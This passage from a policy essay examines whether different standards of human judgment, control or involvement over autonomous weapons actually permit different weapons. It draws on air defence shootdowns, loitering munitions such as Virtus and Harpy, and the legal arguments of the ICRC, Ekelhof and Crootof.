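A rule requiring a human decision would not have saved Flight 655. People on the Vincennes overlooked correct information on a display, whereas the Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong. Automatic fire would not necessarily have been safer. A target profile limited to fast, low-flying missiles would have excluded a climbing airliner, but one that included fighter jets might not have.

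### Whether supervision has become nominal

Bode and Watts argued in a 2021 study that automation has made human control over some air defence engagements "meaningless". They used public sources to catalogue automated functions in 28 air defence systems. They recorded response times and how many targets each system could handle at once as rough measures of operators' latitude. They also examined the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

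Bode and Watts found that over several decades operators had moved from actively controlling automated air defence systems to monitoring them. Monitoring is dull most of the time, so operators' attention drifts, and then they suddenly have only seconds to spot an error in a complicated system. People who no longer perform the task themselves also find it harder to tell when the software is performing it badly. Bode and Watts conclude that the operators' role is both minimal and "impossibly complex", and that officials often blame operators for failures of design and management.

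They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and understand the situation around them. Operators must also be able to question the software, ideally with information from another source. A chance to abort is necessary but not sufficient. The Patriot crews, for example, had a minute to decide, but most of these other conditions were missing.

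The study explains failures better than it measures how common they are, because Bode and Watts chose cases that had ended in disaster, and crews who correctly held fire are seldom investigated. The captain of the Sides is one person whose judgment worked. The catalogue relies partly on manufacturers' claims, and the rules under which crews use these systems are mostly secret. It is not certain which mode the crew was using in the case of Flight 752. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them.

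They also argue more broadly that using these systems has quietly led governments to accept a very small human role. Some supporters of a treaty have accepted it too. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they targeted munitions, worked within tight limits and could be overridden by a person.

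Defenders of automation reply that there is no safer way to counter fast threats. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that the speeds involved left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks says that some weapons, such as ship defences, can work less well with a person in the loop. After the 2003 shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get permission from air force controllers before firing. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

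The reply is convincing for a missile that is seconds from a ship, since waiting for approval could kill the crew. It does not justify every choice about how to set up an air defence system. In 2003 the army could have narrowed the missile profile, loaded the right codes and taught crews about false alarms without slowing Patriot's response to a real missile. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that the judgment that counts is the one people make when they authorise force beforehand. The Tornado case supports that view and shows how much harm poor decisions at that stage can do.

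### Drones

The argument from speed is weaker against many drones. The table compares the missile with a hypothetical drone flying at 50 metres per second. For group attacks, it divides the time equally among the targets.

| Attack | Distance at detection | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| One missile | 15 km | 22 seconds |
| Eight missiles together | 15 km | Under 3 seconds |
| One drone | 15 km | 5 minutes |
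| One small drone, detected late | 3 km | 1 minute |
| A hundred drones together | 15 km | 3 seconds |

An operator with five minutes can look at a camera picture, ask air traffic controllers about the object and approve the shot. Bode and Watts quote the maker of one short-range system as advertising an infrared camera that can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. An army that has that much time and still uses automatic mode cannot claim that a person would have been too slow.

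A large attack removes this advantage. In April 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that swarms of cheap drones were very challenging even for forces with the most advanced interceptors, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore must adapt to evolving warfare as global conflicts intensify* (2026). Wong was describing cost and numbers, but more drones also demand more of operators' attention. Operators who can approve each shot against the first few drones might not be able to do so for the next ninety.

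Low speed also makes mistakes more likely. Few harmless objects fly at 680 metres per second, but helicopters and light aircraft can fly at 50, so a profile for drones has to depend more on size, shape or radio signals. Friendly aircraft may also be in the air to help with the defence. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. Both aviators ejected safely. Whether or not automation played a part, the incident shows that ships can mistake friendly aircraft for threats.

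Drones often attack cities and power stations, where wreckage and missed shots can fall on people. An operator with several minutes to decide may do best to fire early, while the drone is still over farmland. Once it is over a block of flats, it may be safer to wait until it has passed, but only if it seems to be heading somewhere less crowded. To account for the people below, the crew would have to add a map of places where the system must not fire, or make the decision themselves.

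American officials have sometimes misunderstood how much freedom their own rules allow in air defence. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to take part in the decision to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this wrong. The directive lets commanders use automatic mode against drones, subject to its other rules.

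Control over effects would allow automatic fire against a swarm approaching a warship on an empty sea. Over a city, it would first require the authorities to close the airspace and the crew to limit where the weapon could fire. If the target over the city were a single slow drone, firing before a person had looked at it would be hard to justify.

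## Whether any weapon passes one standard and fails another

The American and British standards permit some use of sensor-fused shells, anti-radar drones without a data link and ships' guns in automatic mode, as does control over effects. Only direct control, in its strict form, rules out every use of the shells and the drones. So the choice between "judgment", "control" and "involvement" may not determine which weapons an army can have.

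### The argument that the standards allow the same weapons

The argument has three premises:

1. Each standard lets the necessary human role vary with context.
2. People can meet each standard through choices they make before they activate the weapon.
3. Every weapon at issue has at least one use narrow enough to meet all the standards.

If there is one use of the weapon that every standard permits, then no standard bans the weapon outright, so the third premise could support the conclusion by itself. The other two premises explain why such a use should exist. A commander can choose a place and time where the weapon needs little human attention, such as an empty desert, and can provide that attention before launch.

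The argument's conclusion would still hold in some cases where the third premise is false. If a weapon were so erratic that no standard permitted any use of it, it would fail every standard. A counterexample would have to be a weapon with at least one permitted use under one standard and none under another.

If the premises hold, none of the three terms bans a weapon by itself, but armies could still end up with different weapons depending on which standard they follow. Suppose one standard let a drone hunt tanks over most battlefields, while another let it do so only over a dry lake bed for ten minutes. Both would permit the drone, but an army under the second standard would have little reason to buy it.

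### Direct control makes no exception for context

What most of the standards require depends on context. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgment, British policy requires "context-appropriate" human involvement, and the control needed over a weapon's effects varies with the circumstances of each attack. A strict rule of direct control, however, requires the same control in an empty desert as in a city.

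The BONUS shell and a Harpy drone without a data link each pass one standard and fail another. The US Army has bought BONUS, but an army required to keep strict direct control over its weapons could not use it anywhere, because nobody can approve or stop a particular strike.

It is less clear that the word "control" is responsible. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all support "meaningful human control". State X requires informed human approval of everything a weapon does. State Y requires an operator who can monitor the weapon and veto its actions. State Z considers the original programming to be enough control. X and Y would have to give up BONUS, while Z could keep it, though all three could honestly endorse the same phrase at the UN. Someone may have held Z's view, since Crootof cites an account of a 2014 meeting at which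 an American delegate implied that people control autonomous weapons because they program them.

The word "judgment" can carry a strict rule just as well, as it does in the US Senate's draft defence bill.

A defender of the argument might reply that hardly anyone uses "human control" to mean direct control, and there is some support for this. In an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a researcher who helped develop the concept writes that the earliest arguments for meaningful human control did not require physical control over the weapon. The researcher takes human control to include all the structures that people create to manage war. The ICRC also told the UN in September 2026 that the law does not necessarily require direct control.

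But Sri Lanka asked for real-time control at the same meeting, so at least one government supports the strict reading. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria warned against control that was only nominal. Neither statement settles whether somebody must be able to stop each attack, which determines whether BONUS passes.

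### Whether choices before launch are enough

The second premise also holds for the American and British standards and for control over effects, at least on short missions. Ireland proposed at the UN that people retain the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The premise might not have held under that standard, because its strictest reading would exclude every autonomous weapon that people cannot call back.

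Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell either. A treaty on autonomous weapons could exclude ordinary shells, but it would then need a reason to treat them differently from autonomous shells that nobody can recall.

Suppose gunners fire an ordinary shell and a BONUS shell at the same tank, and a bus arrives while both are in the air. The ordinary shell will still land near its aim point, so it will hit the bus if the bus has stopped there. The BONUS submunitions might strike the bus anywhere in their search area, or they might ignore it and strike the tank. Which shell is more dangerous depends on where the bus is and how good the sensors are.

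However, gunners choose where an ordinary shell will land, whereas they know less about what BONUS will hit because that depends partly on what its sensors find after firing. This is a good reason to require gunners to check the area more carefully before firing BONUS, but a weak reason to require a means of recall for a weapon that is in the air for about a minute.

Time gives a better reason. Assume that civilian vehicles reach a remote valley at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours of the last human decision is:

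1 − e^(−*t*/10)

| Time since the last human decision | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|
| One minute | 0.2% |
| Thirty minutes | 5% |
| Nine hours, the Harpy's advertised endurance | 59% |
| Three days | 99.9% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a drone that cannot be recalled from a nine-hour search is more worrying than a shell. Norway's milder reading of the proposal would require the capacity to act, but only when the law calls for a new judgment. On that reading, the shell would pass, the nine-hour search would probably fail, and the same drone with a ten-minute timer might pass. The duty would then restrict how an army used the drone without banning it.

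The 1907 Hague convention on naval contact mines took a similar approach. The ICRC points out that it required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Unanchored mines had to do so within one hour. A navy could lay a drifting mine that nobody could call back, but only if a mechanism disabled it in time. The rule was partly about "control", but which mines a navy could lay depended on the time limit and the mechanism.

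### Weapons that target people

The hardest tests of the third premise are weapons that even supporters of limited regulation find troubling. In August 2026 the ICRC's Laurent Gisel counted weapons that target people among "the most unacceptable" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

A drone whose target profile is the heat and shape of a person would face demanding reviews in the United States and Britain, but neither "judgment" nor "involvement" would bar it.

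Requiring control over effects might leave such a drone with very few uses, since soldiers can surrender at any moment. A very short search would reduce that problem. If an observer saw six soldiers firing from a trench and sent the drone there at once, their status would have little time to change.

But in that case the observer has already picked out the six soldiers. American policy would probably class the attack as semi-autonomous, although the drone might still count as an autonomous weapon under the UN characterization. So the drone is easiest to justify when its own choice of target matters least, and a standard of control over effects permits it only in a narrow range of uses.

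The ICRC's proposed ban would close this gap by forbidding states "in all circumstances" to develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording about triggering closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC also proposed where its two target rules should go in the UN draft. It put the ban on targeting people in a separate paragraph, just before the one on judgment and control. It included the limit to military objectives by nature in the judgment and control paragraph, as one of the measures listed there. The ICRC therefore seems to regard the limit as a way of exercising control, and the ban as applying however much control people have.

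Existing law does not clearly bar these weapons. The ICRC considers their use "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the need for targets whose legal status stays the same between activation and strike. Yet it describes the prohibitions it wants as additional to existing law, and it would have less need for them if the law already barred these weapons.

If states adopted the ban, the drone could comply with American policy but violate the treaty. The difference would come from the separate prohibition, which would have the same effect in a treaty that used the term "human judgment" or "human involvement".

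### Weapons that keep learning in the field

A drone might leave the factory able to recognise one model of tank, then retrain itself during a campaign on what it sees. It could begin to treat the fuel trucks that follow tanks as targets, and later add other vehicles that often travel with them, including ambulances, without any person approving either change.

Someone defending the third premise could propose sending this drone to a sealed stretch of desert containing only enemy tanks. The drone would find nothing else to hit, whatever it had learned, so it would seem to have one acceptable use.

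International humanitarian law (IHL) has one rule against indiscriminate attacks, which concerns the circumstances of a particular attack, and another against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. On the ICRC's reading, the second rule requires that people be able to use an autonomous weapon lawfully in all its "normal or expected circumstances". If an army plans to use the drone near roads and villages, one safe mission in a sealed desert is not enough to make the drone lawful.

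The ICRC concludes that weapons whose behaviour changes unpredictably through machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It also thinks a weapon needs a new legal review if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. This would be difficult in practice, because a drone that changed its target profile between two strikes would need a review before the second.

The drone would fail the American and British standards too, because nobody has tested its changes or set bounds on them. It would also fail both versions of human control unless a person could check each target. If a person checked and approved each target, it would be a different kind of weapon. The standards all reject it as an autonomous weapon, so it doesn't show that they permit different weapons. Existing law probably bars it as well.

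Learning within fixed bounds is harder to judge. Suppose a drone only adjusts its heat threshold as the ground cools at night, within a tested range. American and British officials could plausibly accept this, and Israel's position at the UN would allow it, but the ICRC is more doubtful. They disagree about whether the bounds make the drone predictable enough, and they could disagree about that whether the standard was "judgment", "control" or "involvement".

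The ICRC also has doubts about complex swarms, because users might be able to predict a swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. That reason is not enough on its own, because gunners also predict where a shell will land only as a set of probabilities, and they can fire lawfully if they know the spread and it is small enough. The case for banning a swarm is stronger if testers cannot work out the probabilities, or if the likely outcomes include too many strikes on civilians.

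### Weapons that search wide areas for days

The last candidate is a drone that patrols a long stretch of coast for three days and attacks any military vehicle it recognises. As with the six-hour search for radars, neither "judgment" nor "involvement" bars it, but requiring control over effects would forbid the mission on an inhabited coast.

Existing law would probably forbid it there too. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to release an autonomous weapon against military troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A commander must also think about the military advantage of each strike. An army truck carrying ammunition to a battle may matter much less once the battle is over.

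The law gives commanders some flexibility when several strikes serve one purpose. In another of the ICRC's examples, an army sends loitering munitions against radars that belong to one air defence network. The army may weigh the advantage of destroying each radar in light of the whole attack, but the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits. An open-ended patrol against anything military that appears is hard to describe as such an event.

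These rules forbid some of the drone's missions but allow others. It could search for an hour in a closed military zone, or perhaps for days over a remote sea where only enemy warships could match its target profile. Every standard except direct control could permit at least one of these missions.

If a treaty capped every search at one hour, a drone that could only run searches of three days or longer would have no permitted use until engineers added a timer. Neither the American nor the British standard contains such a cap, so the drone could pass both and fail the treaty. The cap would again explain the difference, whether the treaty required human "judgment", "control" or "involvement".

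### The same weapons under different words

In several cases, governments that prefer different terms own or are buying the same weapons. This suggests that the choice of term does not decide which weapons armies can have.

One of these is Virtus, a loitering munition from the German company STARK. STARK (2026) lists a range of more than 130 kilometres and an endurance of up to 90 minutes. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders for 2,200 Virtus drones and 4,300 of Helsing's similar HX-2 (Großwald, *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*). Two German attack drone variants passed live-fire trials that November (Höller, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026). In December a reconnaissance regiment became the first Danish military unit to finish training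 on Virtus (hartpunkt, *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein*, 2026).

Germany and Denmark describe the human role differently. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2018 to reject autonomous weapons outside human control, while Denmark used the phrase "human involvement" at the UN in 2026. Several countries use the Patriot missile system, and in 2013 the United States, Germany and the Netherlands all sent Patriot batteries to Turkey for the same NATO mission.

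| State | How it describes the human role | Weapons it fields or is buying | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Patriot, Phalanx, BONUS | Bode and Watts; The Monitor |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Phalanx | POST |
| Germany | Human control | Patriot, Virtus, HX-2 | 2018 coalition agreement; 2013 NATO mission; Großwald |
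| Netherlands | Human control, which planning before launch can provide | Patriot | Amoroso and Tamburrini; 2013 NATO mission |
| Israel | "Control and human judgment" | Iron Dome | United Nations; Bode and Watts |
| Denmark | "Human involvement" | Virtus | United Nations; hartpunkt |

The overlap between these governments' arsenals fits the argument that the choice of noun has little effect on which weapons are permitted, but it is weak evidence. Strict direct control is the version most likely to bar a weapon, and none of these governments has adopted it as a rule for all its weapons, nor does any treaty impose it. Their arsenals would therefore look the same today even if that rule would bar some of the weapons in them.

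Existing weapons may also have influenced the wording of the standards. Patriot and Phalanx are much older than the current standards, and governments had an obvious reason to choose wording that let them keep both. NATO members also buy similar equipment because they fight together. Price, alliances and the threat from missiles probably explain more of the table than the choice between "judgment", "control" and "involvement".

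Countries that own the same weapon may also use it differently. One might require its crew to approve every Patriot launch while another lets its crew switch on automatic mode, and the rules for doing so are mostly secret. The Virtus purchases show even less, because they do not establish that the drone will choose its own targets. If an operator always chooses them, nearly every version of the standards permits the drone.

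Weapons now in use may also be too tightly constrained to show where the standards differ. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines a notable exception, and that many of these weapons stay in one place. Weapons supervised this way can satisfy a moderate rule of direct control as well as the American and British standards. The standards would give different results only for weapons with looser constraints, and armies have so far fielded fewer of those.

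### Whether a standard has ever stopped or changed a weapon

No government is publicly known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon because it failed one of these standards. The standards may still matter, since officials may reject designs in secret and engineers may drop an idea early because they expect officials to reject it.

The spending limits on Germany's drone order don't show a weapon passing one standard and failing another, because they concern only money. The budget committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required parliament to approve further spending. Germany also ordered the Virtus drone despite earlier technical failures. The Jerusalem Post reported that Virtus missed both its targets in trials that British and German evaluators watched in Kenya, and that one drone caught fire on impact after a battery malfunction. These failures raised questions about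 reliability, which matters under all the standards.

The closest example of a modified weapon is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. The original version, which entered service in 2005, could use radar to find and strike vehicles by itself after launch. That suited a battle against columns of tanks but not the war in Afghanistan, where enemy vehicles mixed with civilian ones. Britain added a laser seeker so that a person could mark the vehicle to hit.

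The human role in choosing targets thus changed the missile's hardware. But Britain made the change years before it adopted its "human involvement" standard, to meet the needs and rules of a particular war. The newer missile also kept its radar, so Britain could restrict the weapon's use among civilians without giving up the technology.

### Ekelhof's case for looking at military practice

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate spends too much time on words and weapons, and too little on how armies choose targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) is based on research with more than fifty military practitioners, along with targeting courses and exercises. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research.

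In NATO operations, targeting is a cycle of six phases. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. The force commander turns the leaders' aims into military objectives, and staff then identify, check and rank suitable targets before matching a weapon to each one. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work. People therefore exercise much of their control before anyone chooses a weapon.

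In a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof described what this means for an F-16 pilot. The pilot is to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. The pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, aim points and advice on which bombs to use. Commanders, lawyers and intelligence staff have already approved the attack.

The pilot flies within range, and a computer displays a suggested release time. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite navigation. The pilot does not have to see the compound and makes no new legal assessment during the flight. Someone who looked only at the cockpit might conclude that a person was pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. Ekelhof argues that it makes more sense to ask whether the whole military organisation controls the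 critical decisions.

On this view, the disputes over labels are mostly about marginal differences, which matter less than the similarities between the detailed versions of "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a later article by Ekelhof, goes further, arguing that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice and that it may not be the best way to describe the human role.

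The F-16 example supports the second premise, because nearly all the important decisions come before the pilot releases the bomb. But the bomb is not an autonomous weapon. Somebody chose that particular compound, which will still be there when the pilot arrives. With a drone that searches a region for any tank, the staff can approve a type of target and an area, but nobody in the organisation chooses the tank, however many people share control.

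It can also make responsibility harder to trace. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and argues that investigators should ask about the designers and the campaign planner as well as the operator. That is sensible, since any of them might have prevented the deaths. But each may have wrongly assumed that another had checked for civilians.

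Military practice is also a limited guide because it shows what armies do, which may differ from what they ought to do. Ekelhof does not claim that current practice is always enough. In the 2018 article, Ekelhof warns that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could cause an unacceptable loss of control, and in the blog post accepts that meaningful human control might still help set a minimum. Somebody would then have to define that minimum, which would reopen the dispute over wording.

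### Crootof's minimum from existing law

Rebecca Crootof, also a legal scholar, looks for the minimum in existing law. Crootof is less bothered than Ekelhof by vague terms, because states often find it easier to agree on a principle and work out its meaning later. The rule against indiscriminate weapons developed this way. It clearly forbids some weapons, but governments can disagree about others. When campaigners argued that it already outlawed anti-personnel mines, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which disabled themselves, were not inherently unlawful.

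Crootof argues that meaningful human control must never weaken the protections people already have under the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It can add to these rules, for example by giving an operator more chances to spare civilians. But Crootof would reject any definition that prioritized human control even when doing so put soldiers and civilians in more danger.

A commander might have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot. The bomber puts a person closer to the target, but the munition may be accurate enough to need less explosive, and it keeps the pilot out of danger. A rule that always required the option with more human control could lead the commander to choose the worse one. Crootof, like Horowitz and Scharre, also objects to definitions so strict that they would outlaw ordinary projectiles.

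If governments accepted this condition, they could not require direct control in cases where an autonomous weapon was safer for everyone. BONUS would then be a counterexample only where a person could do better, and the standards would come much closer to permitting the same weapons.

The munition is more accurate because it has better guidance, and a person still chooses its target. The example therefore does not show that letting a weapon choose its own target would make people safer. Showing that would require separate evidence for each kind of weapon and each place it is used.

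Existing law is also an unreliable minimum standard where governments disagree about what it requires. Israel and the ICRC, for instance, disagree about whether a person must assess each use of an autonomous weapon beforehand. Both could promise to follow existing law and still allow quite different missions.

Crootof's concern for soldiers also goes further than the law. Governments may give up a weapon that protects their own troops if they think it harms civilians too much. Many gave up anti-personnel mines, despite any advantage the mines had given their armies.

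Accountability is another reason someone might accept a slightly less accurate weapon in exchange for direct control. Crootof concedes that even if a commander carefully deploys a well-tested autonomous weapon, it could do something that would be a serious violation of IHL. If nobody had acted wilfully, there might be nobody to punish under international criminal law. A person who had approved the strike would at least be easier to question.

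Crootof proposes making states pay compensation under a system of "war torts", even if nobody is proved to have committed a crime. Without this, a person put in charge of each strike could become a scapegoat, especially if they were poorly trained. In *Humans in the Loop*, a later paper on people who share decisions with algorithms, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found that laws already affect whether people keep a role, and often cause problems in doing so. A law could cause such problems by requiring an operator but leaving them no time or information.
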